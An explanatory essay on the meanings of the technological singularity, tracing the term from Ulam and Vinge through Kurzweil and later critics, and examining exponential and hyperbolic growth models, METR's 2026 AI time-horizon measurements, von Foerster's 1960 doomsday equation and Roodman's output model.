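# The Technological Singularity: What It Means and How to Prepare for Rapid Change

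## What the word means and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology changes so fast, or becomes so capable, that human life is fundamentally different afterwards. In most accounts artificial intelligence plays the main role, but writers use the term to mean different things. Some mean only that technology improves by a steady percentage every year. Others mean that machines will design their own successors, or that nobody can forecast what comes next. These claims rest on different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

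### Two borrowed meanings

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. The relevant example is 1/(T − t), where t is the present time and T is a fixed date. One year before T, the expression equals 1. It reaches 10 about five weeks before T and 1,000 about nine hours before. At T it has no value, because the denominator is zero, and after T it is negative, which would make no sense for a population or an economy.

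The singularity is therefore a property of the formula, and anything real that the formula describes must stop following it before T. For example, an idealised bouncing ball might lose the same fraction of its energy at every bounce. The bounces come closer together, and on paper their frequency becomes infinite at a definite moment, which is when the ball comes to rest.

Physicists use the word for something more drastic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) defines a spacetime singularity as a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure. By the most widely accepted criterion, a spacetime is singular if it contains a path that ends, so that a traveller following it would have nowhere further to go after a finite time. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts singularities, and many physicists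 conclude that the theory fails there. Newton's theory similarly assigns an infinite gravitational potential to a point particle, which nobody believes is real.

A black hole has a singularity at its centre, surrounded by an event horizon. Nothing inside the horizon can escape, not even light. Writers on technology often confuse the two. The known laws of physics break down at the singularity, and so does our ability to predict, as the physicist Stephen Hawking wrote in a passage quoted by the Long Now Foundation. The laws still work at the horizon. An astronaut falling through it would notice nothing unusual, and no measurement she made there could show that she had crossed. Calling the technological singularity an event horizon therefore suggests, perhaps unintentionally, that people could pass the point of no return without knowing it.

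### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether anything real could behave like 1/(T − t), even for a while, depends on how it grows. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, so a quantity x increases at a constant rate. Exponential growth adds the same percentage in every period, so x increases at a rate proportional to x, and every doubling takes the same time. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises with x, and the doublings shorten so fast that the formula reaches infinity on a finite date, the finite-time singularity. In the simplest hyperbolic case, x increases at a rate proportional to x².

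The table follows three quantities that all start at 1 and all take ten years to reach 2.

| Doubling | Linear: 1 + t/10 | Exponential: 2^(t/10) | Hyperbolic: 20/(20 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 2 to 4 | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 4 to 8 | 40 years | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| 8 to 16 | 80 years | 10 years | 1.25 years |
| 16 to 32 | 160 years | 10 years | 0.625 years |
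| All doublings together | no limit | no limit | 20 years |

The total in the hyperbolic column never passes 20 years, no matter how many doublings one adds. The exponential quantity, by contrast, is finite on every date, so it has no singularity in the mathematical sense. Anyone who says that exponential progress leads to a singularity is using the word in a different sense.

A short record is not enough to distinguish linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth. After five years, the hyperbolic quantity is the smallest, at 1.33, compared with 1.41 for the exponential and 1.5 for the linear. The differences become clear only after two or three doublings.

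### From Ulam's obituary to Kurzweil's book

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had already applied the mathematical idea to human affairs in an 1873 essay, which the futurist David Wood discusses in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* Maxwell's "singular points" were moments when an influence too small to notice decides a large outcome, as when a spark starts a forest fire, so prediction fails. The modern use of the word comes from a different source, an obituary.

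The mathematician and computing pioneer John von Neumann died in 1957. His friend Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation they had about the accelerating progress of technology. Ulam wrote that humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life as people knew it could not continue.

The wording of this sentence is Ulam's, though later writers often present it as von Neumann's. Transpolitica does this, as does Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity*, which also attributes the phrase "event horizon" to him. Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, points out that a magazine article wrongly dated the remark to 1958, the year after von Neumann's death. The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1957) show that Ulam sent the physicist Robert Oppenheimer a first draft of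 the obituary on 30 December 1957. In the published text, Ulam puts a remark by von Neumann about the future of science in quotation marks, but reports the singularity conversation in the next sentence without them. It is unknown which of the two men supplied the word "singularity".

It is also unclear from the obituary how technically Ulam meant "essential singularity." He was writing for the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, whose readers would have known the phrase as a technical term. The function 1/(T − t) goes to infinity near T, whereas a function near an essential singularity approaches no value, finite or infinite. The technical meaning would therefore suit a claim about unpredictability better than one about infinite growth. Ulam's sentence does not mention intelligent machines.

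In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine better than any person at all intellectual work, including the design of machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later connected the word "singularity" with such machines. By his own account, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* reproduces, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he wrote in the magazine *Omni* that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that this change would be as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also wrote that an author who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

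Ten years later, Vinge described a point "where our models must be discarded" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He read von Neumann as still thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, the world would get only a glut of technical riches, "never properly absorbed".

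Other people already took the word to mean something close to the possibility that Vinge set aside. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also cites, a character explains that Singularity will occur when technology changes so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us". The character credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge", treating Vinge's first and last names as two people.

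The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a mass readership in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter defines the singularity as a "future period", rather than a single moment, in which change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. The chapter compares this to matter falling towards a black hole's event horizon. On the book's website, Kurzweil instead began his explanation with machine intelligence that first matches human intelligence and then far surpasses it.

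### Attempts to sort the meanings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) that people were mixing up distinct theories of the singularity. He separated three schools and gave each a modest "core" claim and a "strong" one.

Yudkowsky associated the Accelerating Change school with Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, that can be used to predict when AI will arrive. The Event Horizon school is Vinge's. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will produce a future far stranger than new gadgets could, and its strong claim is that anyone less intelligent than those minds cannot predict this future at all. The Intelligence Explosion school descends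 from Good, and Yudkowsky counted himself a member. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a critical mass of uranium, and that this leads to superintelligence before the process reaches any physical limit.

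Yudkowsky's main point is that the strong claims conflict, while the core claims support one another. If technological progress speeds itself up, smarter-than-human minds are likely to come sooner. Those minds would speed up progress further, and a world that contains them is likely to be strange.

Yudkowsky illustrates the conflict with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Suppose smarter-than-human AI arrives in 2040 and a forecaster extends the law to 2099. That gives 29 or 30 more doublings, and chips with several hundred million times as many transistors. If the future after 2040 is absolutely unpredictable, the forecaster cannot justify any figure. If the strong Intelligence Explosion claim is right, the figure is too low for 2099, because the two-year doubling was observed while human engineers designed the chips, and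 the new designers would think at the speed of transistors. The claim of absolute unpredictability also conflicts with the Intelligence Explosion claim, because "progress will then speed up enormously" is itself a prediction about the future after 2040. An argument that dates the singularity by extending smooth curves, then claims that what follows is totally unpredictable, therefore rests on premises that cannot both be true.

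In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings in the literature. Five stay close to Yudkowsky's schools: accelerating change, technology that speeds up its own development, the intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence by any route, and the prediction horizon. Another is a phase transition to a new form of organisation, like single cells combining into bodies. In the "complexity disaster", growing interconnection increases both rewards and instability until a crisis changes the dynamics. The last two are nearly opposites. "Infinite progress" is a rate of advance that becomes infinite in finite time, and the "inflexion point" is the moment when progress peaks and begins to slow.

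Yudkowsky had already dismissed the inflexion point as a definition from which nothing follows. Sandberg thought that few people, if any, found infinite progress plausible. He regretted the name "singularity" because it leads critics to assume that the theory needs a literal infinity and to ignore all of it as unphysical. He also noted that any of the meanings might apply to a single AI system or to the whole economy, and on timescales from those of computers to those of history.

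In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished three senses of the word, from the weakest claim to the strongest. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. The core sense is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. By "core" Chalmers meant the central meaning of the word, whereas Yudkowsky had used it for the modest claim of each school. Chalmers accepted that the known laws of physics rule out the strict sense, but he kept the name because he thought machines might still go far beyond human capacity in a short time. His loose sense combines acceleration with unpredictability, two ideas that Yudkowsky wanted to keep apart.

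Others avoid the word. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, used more precise terms instead because people had used "singularity" in "many disparate senses". According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, researchers who work on aligning AI with human intentions now seldom use it. Elsewhere, its use has spread. Transpolitica points out that Singularity University, a training organisation, applies it even to digital photography displacing film, and in 2026 some people declared that the singularity had already begun. Nobody can test that claim without knowing which meaning of the word is intended.

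### Five definitions and what would count as evidence

Yudkowsky said a definition should have consequences that follow from it. Another test is whether anyone could tell that the singularity it describes had happened, and the five most important definitions differ a good deal on this.

1. Steady exponential growth. Some measure of technology grows by a constant percentage. An observer can plot the measure on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line, and watch whether the line bends. There is no date to wait for, because in percentage terms each decade looks like the one before.

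2. A finite-time singularity. Growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity on a particular date. An observer can check whether successive doublings get shorter and, as the date approaches, whether the quantity still keeps to the curve. It must leave the curve eventually, so the interesting questions are when it does so and what happens instead.

3. An intelligence explosion. Each generation of AI builds a more capable one, and the series rises rapidly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually all intellectual work. Here one can measure how much of AI research the machines do, and whether each advance makes the next come sooner or whether the remaining problems get harder just as fast.

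4. A prediction horizon. Beyond a certain time, present knowledge no longer supports useful forecasts. An observer can score old forecasts, find how many years ahead they did better than guesswork, and see whether that number is falling. Vinge's stronger claim, that what lies beyond is unknowable in principle, allows no such check in advance.

5. The practical definition. The singularity is the point where change outpaces human ability to keep up. This is the version in Stiegler's story, and none of the three classifications has a place for it. Testing it means comparing two speeds: how fast new technology arrives, and how fast people learn to use it and legislatures and courts revise their rules. The result may differ between a software company and a court. It could also come true without any acceleration in technology, if the institutions slowed down.

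## Steady exponential growth in technology

The first definition on the list needs an explanation of why technology should grow by a steady percentage. The best-known explanation is Kurzweil's.

### The law of accelerating returns

Technological progress speeds up because each stage supplies tools for the next, as when engineers use existing computers to design better ones. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) added a second feedback: as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more money and effort into it, which raises the growth rate. Each method eventually reaches its limits, but he argued that another then replaces it and growth continues. He saw technology as a continuation of biological evolution, which he thought had also sped up, taking billions of years to produce the first cells but only hundreds of thousands to produce *Homo sapiens*.

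Ray Kurzweil's best evidence came from computing. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines belonged to five successive technologies: the mechanical devices of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

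Since these doubling times shrink, the curve is not strictly exponential. Kurzweil called it "double" exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Sandberg put the argument into equations, which are simplified here. Let W be the world's technical knowledge, starting at 1. If W grows in proportion to itself, then W′ = kW, and the solution is the ordinary exponential e^(kt). If computing resources also grow exponentially, as e^(nt), and multiply the rate, then W′ = k·e^(nt)·W, and the solution is exp[(k/n)(e^(nt) − 1)]. This eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential but is still finite on every date. Sandberg did not see why resources should grow independently of knowledge, since better knowledge presumably helps to provide them. If they grow with knowledge, the equations produce a finite-time singularity.

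Kurzweil also estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He appears to have applied the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. The difference hardly matters, because nobody has a unit of progress for checking either number. The case for the law is much stronger for computing speed per dollar, which can be measured.

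### Kurzweil's dates and record

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil defined the Singularity as technological change so extreme that it "represents a rupture in the fabric of human history". He added that growth rates would stay finite. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, gives a similar definition and repeats that growth will stay finite. It says the growth curve will only seem vertical, and only to people who have not enhanced their own brains.

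Ray Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human ...", as quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his forecasts. He predicts that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, which he calls the Singularity. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, kept both dates. The main change was that he could now cite large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as evidence.

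Some of Kurzweil's shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. At a conference in 2003, the biologist James Watson predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that such drugs would be available in five to ten years. They were not, and the obesity drugs that have succeeded since 2021 work mainly by reducing appetite. He also expected Moore's law to end by 2019, but chipmakers continued to fit more transistors on a chip after that, though more slowly. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) predicted that within about twenty years scientists would work out how the brain's several hundred regions operate, and that engineers would apply the same principles in computers. Neuroscientists are still far from this in 2026, and the leading AI systems instead learned from huge collections of text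 and other data. Kurzweil had allowed for other sources of algorithms, and his date of 2029 for human-level AI looks much less eccentric than it did in 2006, but he was wrong about how quickly brain science would advance.

### Why an exponential has no special point

According to *The Singularity Is Near*, technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", the point where an exponential trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it turns explosive. The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) objected that exponential curves do not have knees.

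The algebra is short. Let x(t) = A · 2^(t/d), where d is the doubling time, and look at the curve s years further on:

A · 2^((t + s)/d) = 2^(s/d) · A · 2^(t/d)

The right-hand side is the original curve multiplied by a constant, so moving along an exponential is the same as rescaling the vertical axis. With a doubling time of two years, moving 20 years along the curve multiplies every value by 1,024. If the axes have no numbers, a reader cannot tell which part of the curve a graph shows.

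The apparent knee in an exponential curve comes from the chart's scale and end date. On a linear scale that tops out at the last value, the curve stays in the bottom tenth of the chart until 3.3 doublings before the right-hand edge. With a two-year doubling time, growth seems to take off in about 1993 on a chart that ends in 2000, but in about 2019 if the chart extends to 2026.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, responded to Kurzweil's thesis in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. Anyone who plots exponential growth up to their own day will find a nearly vertical line at the end, as they would have in 1800. Kelly argued that if the singularity is that vertical stretch, it has always been near and always will be.

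In his 2006 response, Kurzweil conceded the mathematics but argued that the same curve has different consequences at different heights. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Growth from 10 million nodes to 80 million changed the world, though it looks identical on a logarithmic chart.

On this view, a moment is special because the curve crosses a fixed level, such as human ability. Changing the chart's units does not change the date of the crossing, because it rescales the curve and the level together. Kurzweil estimates that reproducing the functions of a human brain requires between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second. If affordable computers manage 10^12 and double in speed every two years, they reach the lower figure after 6.6 doublings, or 13 years, and the upper one after 13.3 doublings,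 or 27 years. A hundredfold difference in the estimate therefore shifts the date by only about 13 years.

This answers Kelly's objection, but the date's importance no longer comes from the curve. In the example, speed grows by 41% a year both before and after the crossing. Someone still has to show that a computer as fast as a brain can do what a brain does, and that something important follows. The consequence usually proposed is that machines then take over the design of better machines, which is a separate claim.

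### Charts of milestones

Kelly also reproduced Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity", a chart of major events in biological and technological evolution. One axis shows how long ago each event happened and the other shows how much time passed before the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line. The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line across the most recent decades, which the chart had left out, and the result suggested that the singularity was already happening. Kurzweil called the extension invalid because the time axis was logarithmic.

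He was right about that, but the logarithmic axis also weakens his own chart. If the gap after each event is a fixed fraction of the event's age, the gaps must shrink to zero at whatever date T he chose as the present. The frequency of events then grows as 1/(T − t), which is not exponential growth.

Such a line could appear simply because people remember recent events better. If a historian listed one milestone from 10 years ago, one from 100 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago and so on, the gaps would fall on a perfectly straight line, even if important events had always happened at the same rate. A historian in 1800 could have drawn the same chart. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, tried to make the choice of milestones less arbitrary by collecting turning points from many sources. According to Sandberg, Modis assumed that the shorter the gap associated with an event, the more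 complexity the event added. But combining the lists cannot remove a bias towards recent events that all their compilers share, and his assumption then makes that bias look like acceleration. Modis thought that change might be near its peak and did not expect a singularity of Kurzweil's kind.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already asked whether Kurzweil was picking points to fit his curves. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil answered that the trends became clearer as he added more points, and that no calculating device from around 1901 offered better value than one from around 2001. This is a good answer for computers, since anyone can add the machines he left out, but there is no complete population of milestones to sample from.

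### S-curves and the inflexion point

Modis's alternative was an S-curve, which levels off as it approaches a ceiling. Sandberg uses one such curve for the growth of knowledge, given by the logistic equation X′ = rX(K − X), where K is the ceiling. While X is small, the curve is almost exponential. The percentage growth rate falls from the start, but the amount added each year rises until X reaches half of K, and then falls. The point of fastest growth is the inflexion point, one of the nine meanings of "singularity" that Sandberg found.

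There are good reasons to expect a ceiling on anything that uses up resources. Sandberg points out that even if a civilisation spread through space at the speed of light, the volume it reached would grow only as the cube of time, which exponential growth eventually overtakes. The case is weaker for knowledge, though useful facts may be finite in number and the remaining ones harder to find. Sandberg also cites Rescher's law, under which the number of first-rate scientific findings grows with the logarithm of total investment. If so, exponentially growing investment produces first-rate findings at only a constant rate. Technology could then grow exponentially by one measure and linearly by another.

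Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. He describes the overall trend as a "cascade" of these curves, with a new one beginning as the old one flattens. The history of computing fits this description well, but it does not guarantee that another method will be ready when the current one levels off. Kurzweil himself told Kelly that a forecaster has to check whether one will be.

Early data cannot show whether exponential growth will level off. Suppose a quantity growing along an S-curve has reached 10. If the ceiling is 1,000, it is growing at 99% of its original rate, and if the ceiling is 10,000, at 99.9%. Few real measurements could detect that difference. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, similarly explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it does not fit an S-curve to its data because small differences in the early data lead to wildly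 different estimates of the ceiling.

### Measurements of AI in 2026

METR's data are the best-known current record of exponential growth in AI. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task that the system completes half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to do it. The test set has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR pays professionals to attempt most of them. It then runs the AI systems on the same tasks and fits a curve of success against human time. A system with a two-hour horizon usually takes much less than two hours to do a two-hour task, because it works several times faster than people. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score the results, so a two-hour horizon does not show that a system can do every two-hour job.

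When METR (2026) revised the task set in January, it gave the original estimate, from March 2025, as a doubling about every seven months since 2019. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new doubling time is 3.6 months and that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

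| Estimate published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | 2023 onwards | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| November 2026 | recent models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Part of this acceleration comes from a change in the tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. But 165 days is still well below seven months, so growth probably did speed up around 2023 or 2024. Growth since then could follow a second, steeper exponential. METR found that an exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve did.

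The horizons are less certain than their growth rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At that time, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that systematic errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. This follows from the algebra above, since multiplying every horizon by 2.3 shifts the curve by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the latest pace, but leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. For instance, METR may have given its hardest tasks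 to its most skilled testers, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a broader measure, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the group's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that scores have risen faster since late 2024, when AI companies added a reasoning feature to their models. On 9 November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. This was above the trend but, as Bogaart and colleagues noted, "just one data point". A steady gain in points is linear growth on the index, and is exponential growth only if each point represents the same percentage improvement in some other quantity. Faster growth in hardware is unlikely to explain the record, because Bogaart and colleagues also report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5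 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023.

Some forecasters convert index scores into METR task lengths and extrapolate the trend. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with the companies' records of their own research work. At 80% reliability, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those that AI could handle at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Work that depends on judgement shows a similar gap. In METR's November tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. So far, the steep exponential growth has been shown only for tasks with checkable answers, which are also the easiest tasks for developers to train their models on.

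The best evidence that the trend is still speeding up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the company's internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, probably in large part because AI now helps with the research. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at released models could still see a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate. If METR is right, growth in AI has not been steady over the past two years. But a single doubling of the rate fits a switch to a steeper exponential as well as it fits growth whose doublings keep getting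 shorter.

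## Growth that becomes infinite on a fixed date

The starting growth rate and a measure of how strongly growth speeds up with size are enough to calculate the date on which a hyperbolic formula reaches infinity.

### From a growth rate to a date

The general law is

dx/dt = a · x^(1+e)

Here x is the growing quantity, such as world output, a is a constant, and e measures how strongly the size of x affects its growth rate. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, g = a · x^e. If e is zero, the growth rate is constant and x grows exponentially. Doubling x doubles the growth rate if e is 1 and raises it by 41% if e is 0.5.

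The easiest way to find the date is to follow 1/g, which is a number of years. Since g is proportional to x^e, g itself grows at the rate e·g, and 1/g shrinks at that same percentage rate. Its loss per year is therefore e·g × 1/g, which is simply e. However large x becomes, 1/g falls by e every year, so it reaches zero after

T = 1/(e · g) years

with g taken at the start. At that moment the growth rate is infinite, and so is x.

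If the growth rate starts at 2% a year, 1/g starts at 50 years. If e is 1, 1/g falls by one year each year and reaches zero after 50 years, or after 100 years if e is 0.5.

| Doubling | Length if e = 1 | Growth rate afterwards | Length if e = 0.5 | Growth rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 25 years | 4% | 29.3 years | 2.8% |
| 2 to 4 | 12.5 years | 8% | 20.7 years | 4% |
| 4 to 8 | 6.3 years | 16% | 14.6 years | 5.7% |
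| 8 to 16 | 3.1 years | 32% | 10.4 years | 8% |
| 16 to 32 | 1.6 years | 64% | 7.3 years | 11.3% |
| All doublings together | 50 years | infinite | 100 years | infinite |

Growth becomes infinite on a fixed date for any e above zero, but if e were 0.01, that date would be 5,000 years away. The size of e therefore matters more than the fact that growth is hyperbolic.

In the formula, growth passes through every higher finite rate before it becomes infinite. Economists often use "explosive growth" to mean world output growing by 30% a year or more. If e is 1, growth reaches 30% after about 47 years, when x is 15 times its starting value. If e is 0.5, it does so after about 93 years, when x is 225 times its starting value. Someone can therefore forecast explosive growth without believing that growth will become infinite a few years later.

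### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

The most famous date of this kind has just passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) applied the law to the world's population in *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science* whose full title included the date. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois.

Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle, which leads to an S-curve. This assumption had worked poorly for humans, whose population passed every ceiling that the biologist Raymond Pearl and others had predicted, according to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*. Von Foerster and his two colleagues suggested that people differ from flies because they communicate. People can form coalitions until the whole species is in effect a single player in a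 game against nature, and a bigger coalition may play better. So in their model, the growth rate rises with the population.

They collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the best fit by least squares:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

In the notation above, e is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. The estimates typically differed from the curve by 7%. Under this formula, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half of the remaining time.

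The year 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but the margin of error was five and a half years either way. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The rough date was more robust. According to von Foerster's paper, Charlemagne could have used the population figures of his own time to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

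Running the formula backwards gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd. It also puts the first solitary human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The paper pointed this out and explained that the assumption of communication loses its meaning so far back. It recognized that the curve had a limited range at both ends.

| Year | Population by the formula | Growth rate by the formula | Actual population |
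|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 1.5% | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 3.7% | about 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 14% | about 7.9 billion |
| Start of 2026 | 205 billion | 114% | about 8.3 billion |

The formula was accurate for three decades. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was still slightly larger than the formula predicted. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy around then.

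The growth rate had stopped following the curve much earlier. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* (2025) dates the break in the pattern to about 1966. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has halved since, as Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. From about 1980, the formula required growth faster than that peak. The population stayed close to the curve for another decade or so only because it had previously been above it. Someone checking the growth rate could have become suspicious in the 1970s, although the total showed nothing wrong until the 1990s.

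The cause was a fall in births. Von Foerster and his colleagues had rejected the fear of famine, predicting instead that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death". To prevent this, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, which in 1960 meant cutting the birth rate by about half. Nobody built one for the world, but the average number of children per woman fell from 4.97 in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20. Cohen attributes the fall to people choosing to have fewer children, a possibility the formula left out. By October 2026, demographers in dozens of countries were worrying about low birth rates instead, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

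Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that it was meant tongue-in-cheek. Von Foerster wanted to show that a fixed model of a self-regulating system is hopeless, and that humanity should act on population growth before finite resources forced it to. The subtitle was also conditional: the population would approach infinity if it continued to grow as it had for two thousand years. It would therefore be unfair to treat the paper as a failed prophecy.

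### Why more people once meant faster growth

The 1960 paper explained the feedback only loosely. The economist Michael Kremer explained it more fully in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), using equations that Sandberg reproduces in his review.

Suppose that output Y depends on technology A and population L, with the amount of land fixed:

Y ∝ (A · L)^(1−α)

The constant α reflects the importance of land. Because land is fixed, doubling the population less than doubles output. Kremer assumed, as Thomas Malthus had, that the population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence. Better technology therefore increases the population without making people richer. If α is one half, doubling A doubles the population that the land can feed.

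The last assumption is about ideas. A larger population contains more inventors, and everyone can use an invention at once, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to population: A′ = B·L·A. Combining this with the Malthusian assumption gives

L′ = [B(1 − α)/α] · L²

This is the hyperbolic law with e equal to 1, close to what von Foerster and his colleagues had found by fitting a curve. Kremer tested the idea on population estimates going back a million years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that Kremer estimated e at 1.22 for the data up to 1960, with a standard error of 0.11.

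Kremer's model also helps show what changed in the 1960s. Ideas still spread, but extra output no longer led to more people, which broke the feedback loop from people to ideas and back to people. One explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that new technology raised the value of education, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

Rising output might still have sustained the feedback loop in another way, because a richer world can pay a larger share of its people to do research. Korotayev's *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development* describes world output up to the 1970s as growing in proportion to 1/(T − t)², while population grew hyperbolically. The squared form corresponds to e = 0.5.

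### Roodman's model and the year 2047

David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, modeled output rather than population because he thought output was a better guide to the world's capacity for innovation. His series of gross world product runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, calculated as 4 million people living on $400 a year each, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The early figures are rough, but nearly everyone lived close to subsistence for most of history, so estimating output mostly requires estimating population.

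Earlier researchers had drawn a smooth curve through such data. Roodman added chance at every moment, hoping this would make infinite growth avoidable. He used mathematics that finance specialists had developed for pricing options. In his model, a plague or a lucky invention affects everything that comes after it. Growth became infinite by 3000 BCE in one of his first twenty simulated histories, while in others it had not done so by 5000 CE.

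Starting from 2019, the fitted model gives a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that output never becomes infinite. The median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. The estimate of e is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The same method applied to population gives a later median, 2175, presumably because the data include the decline in births.

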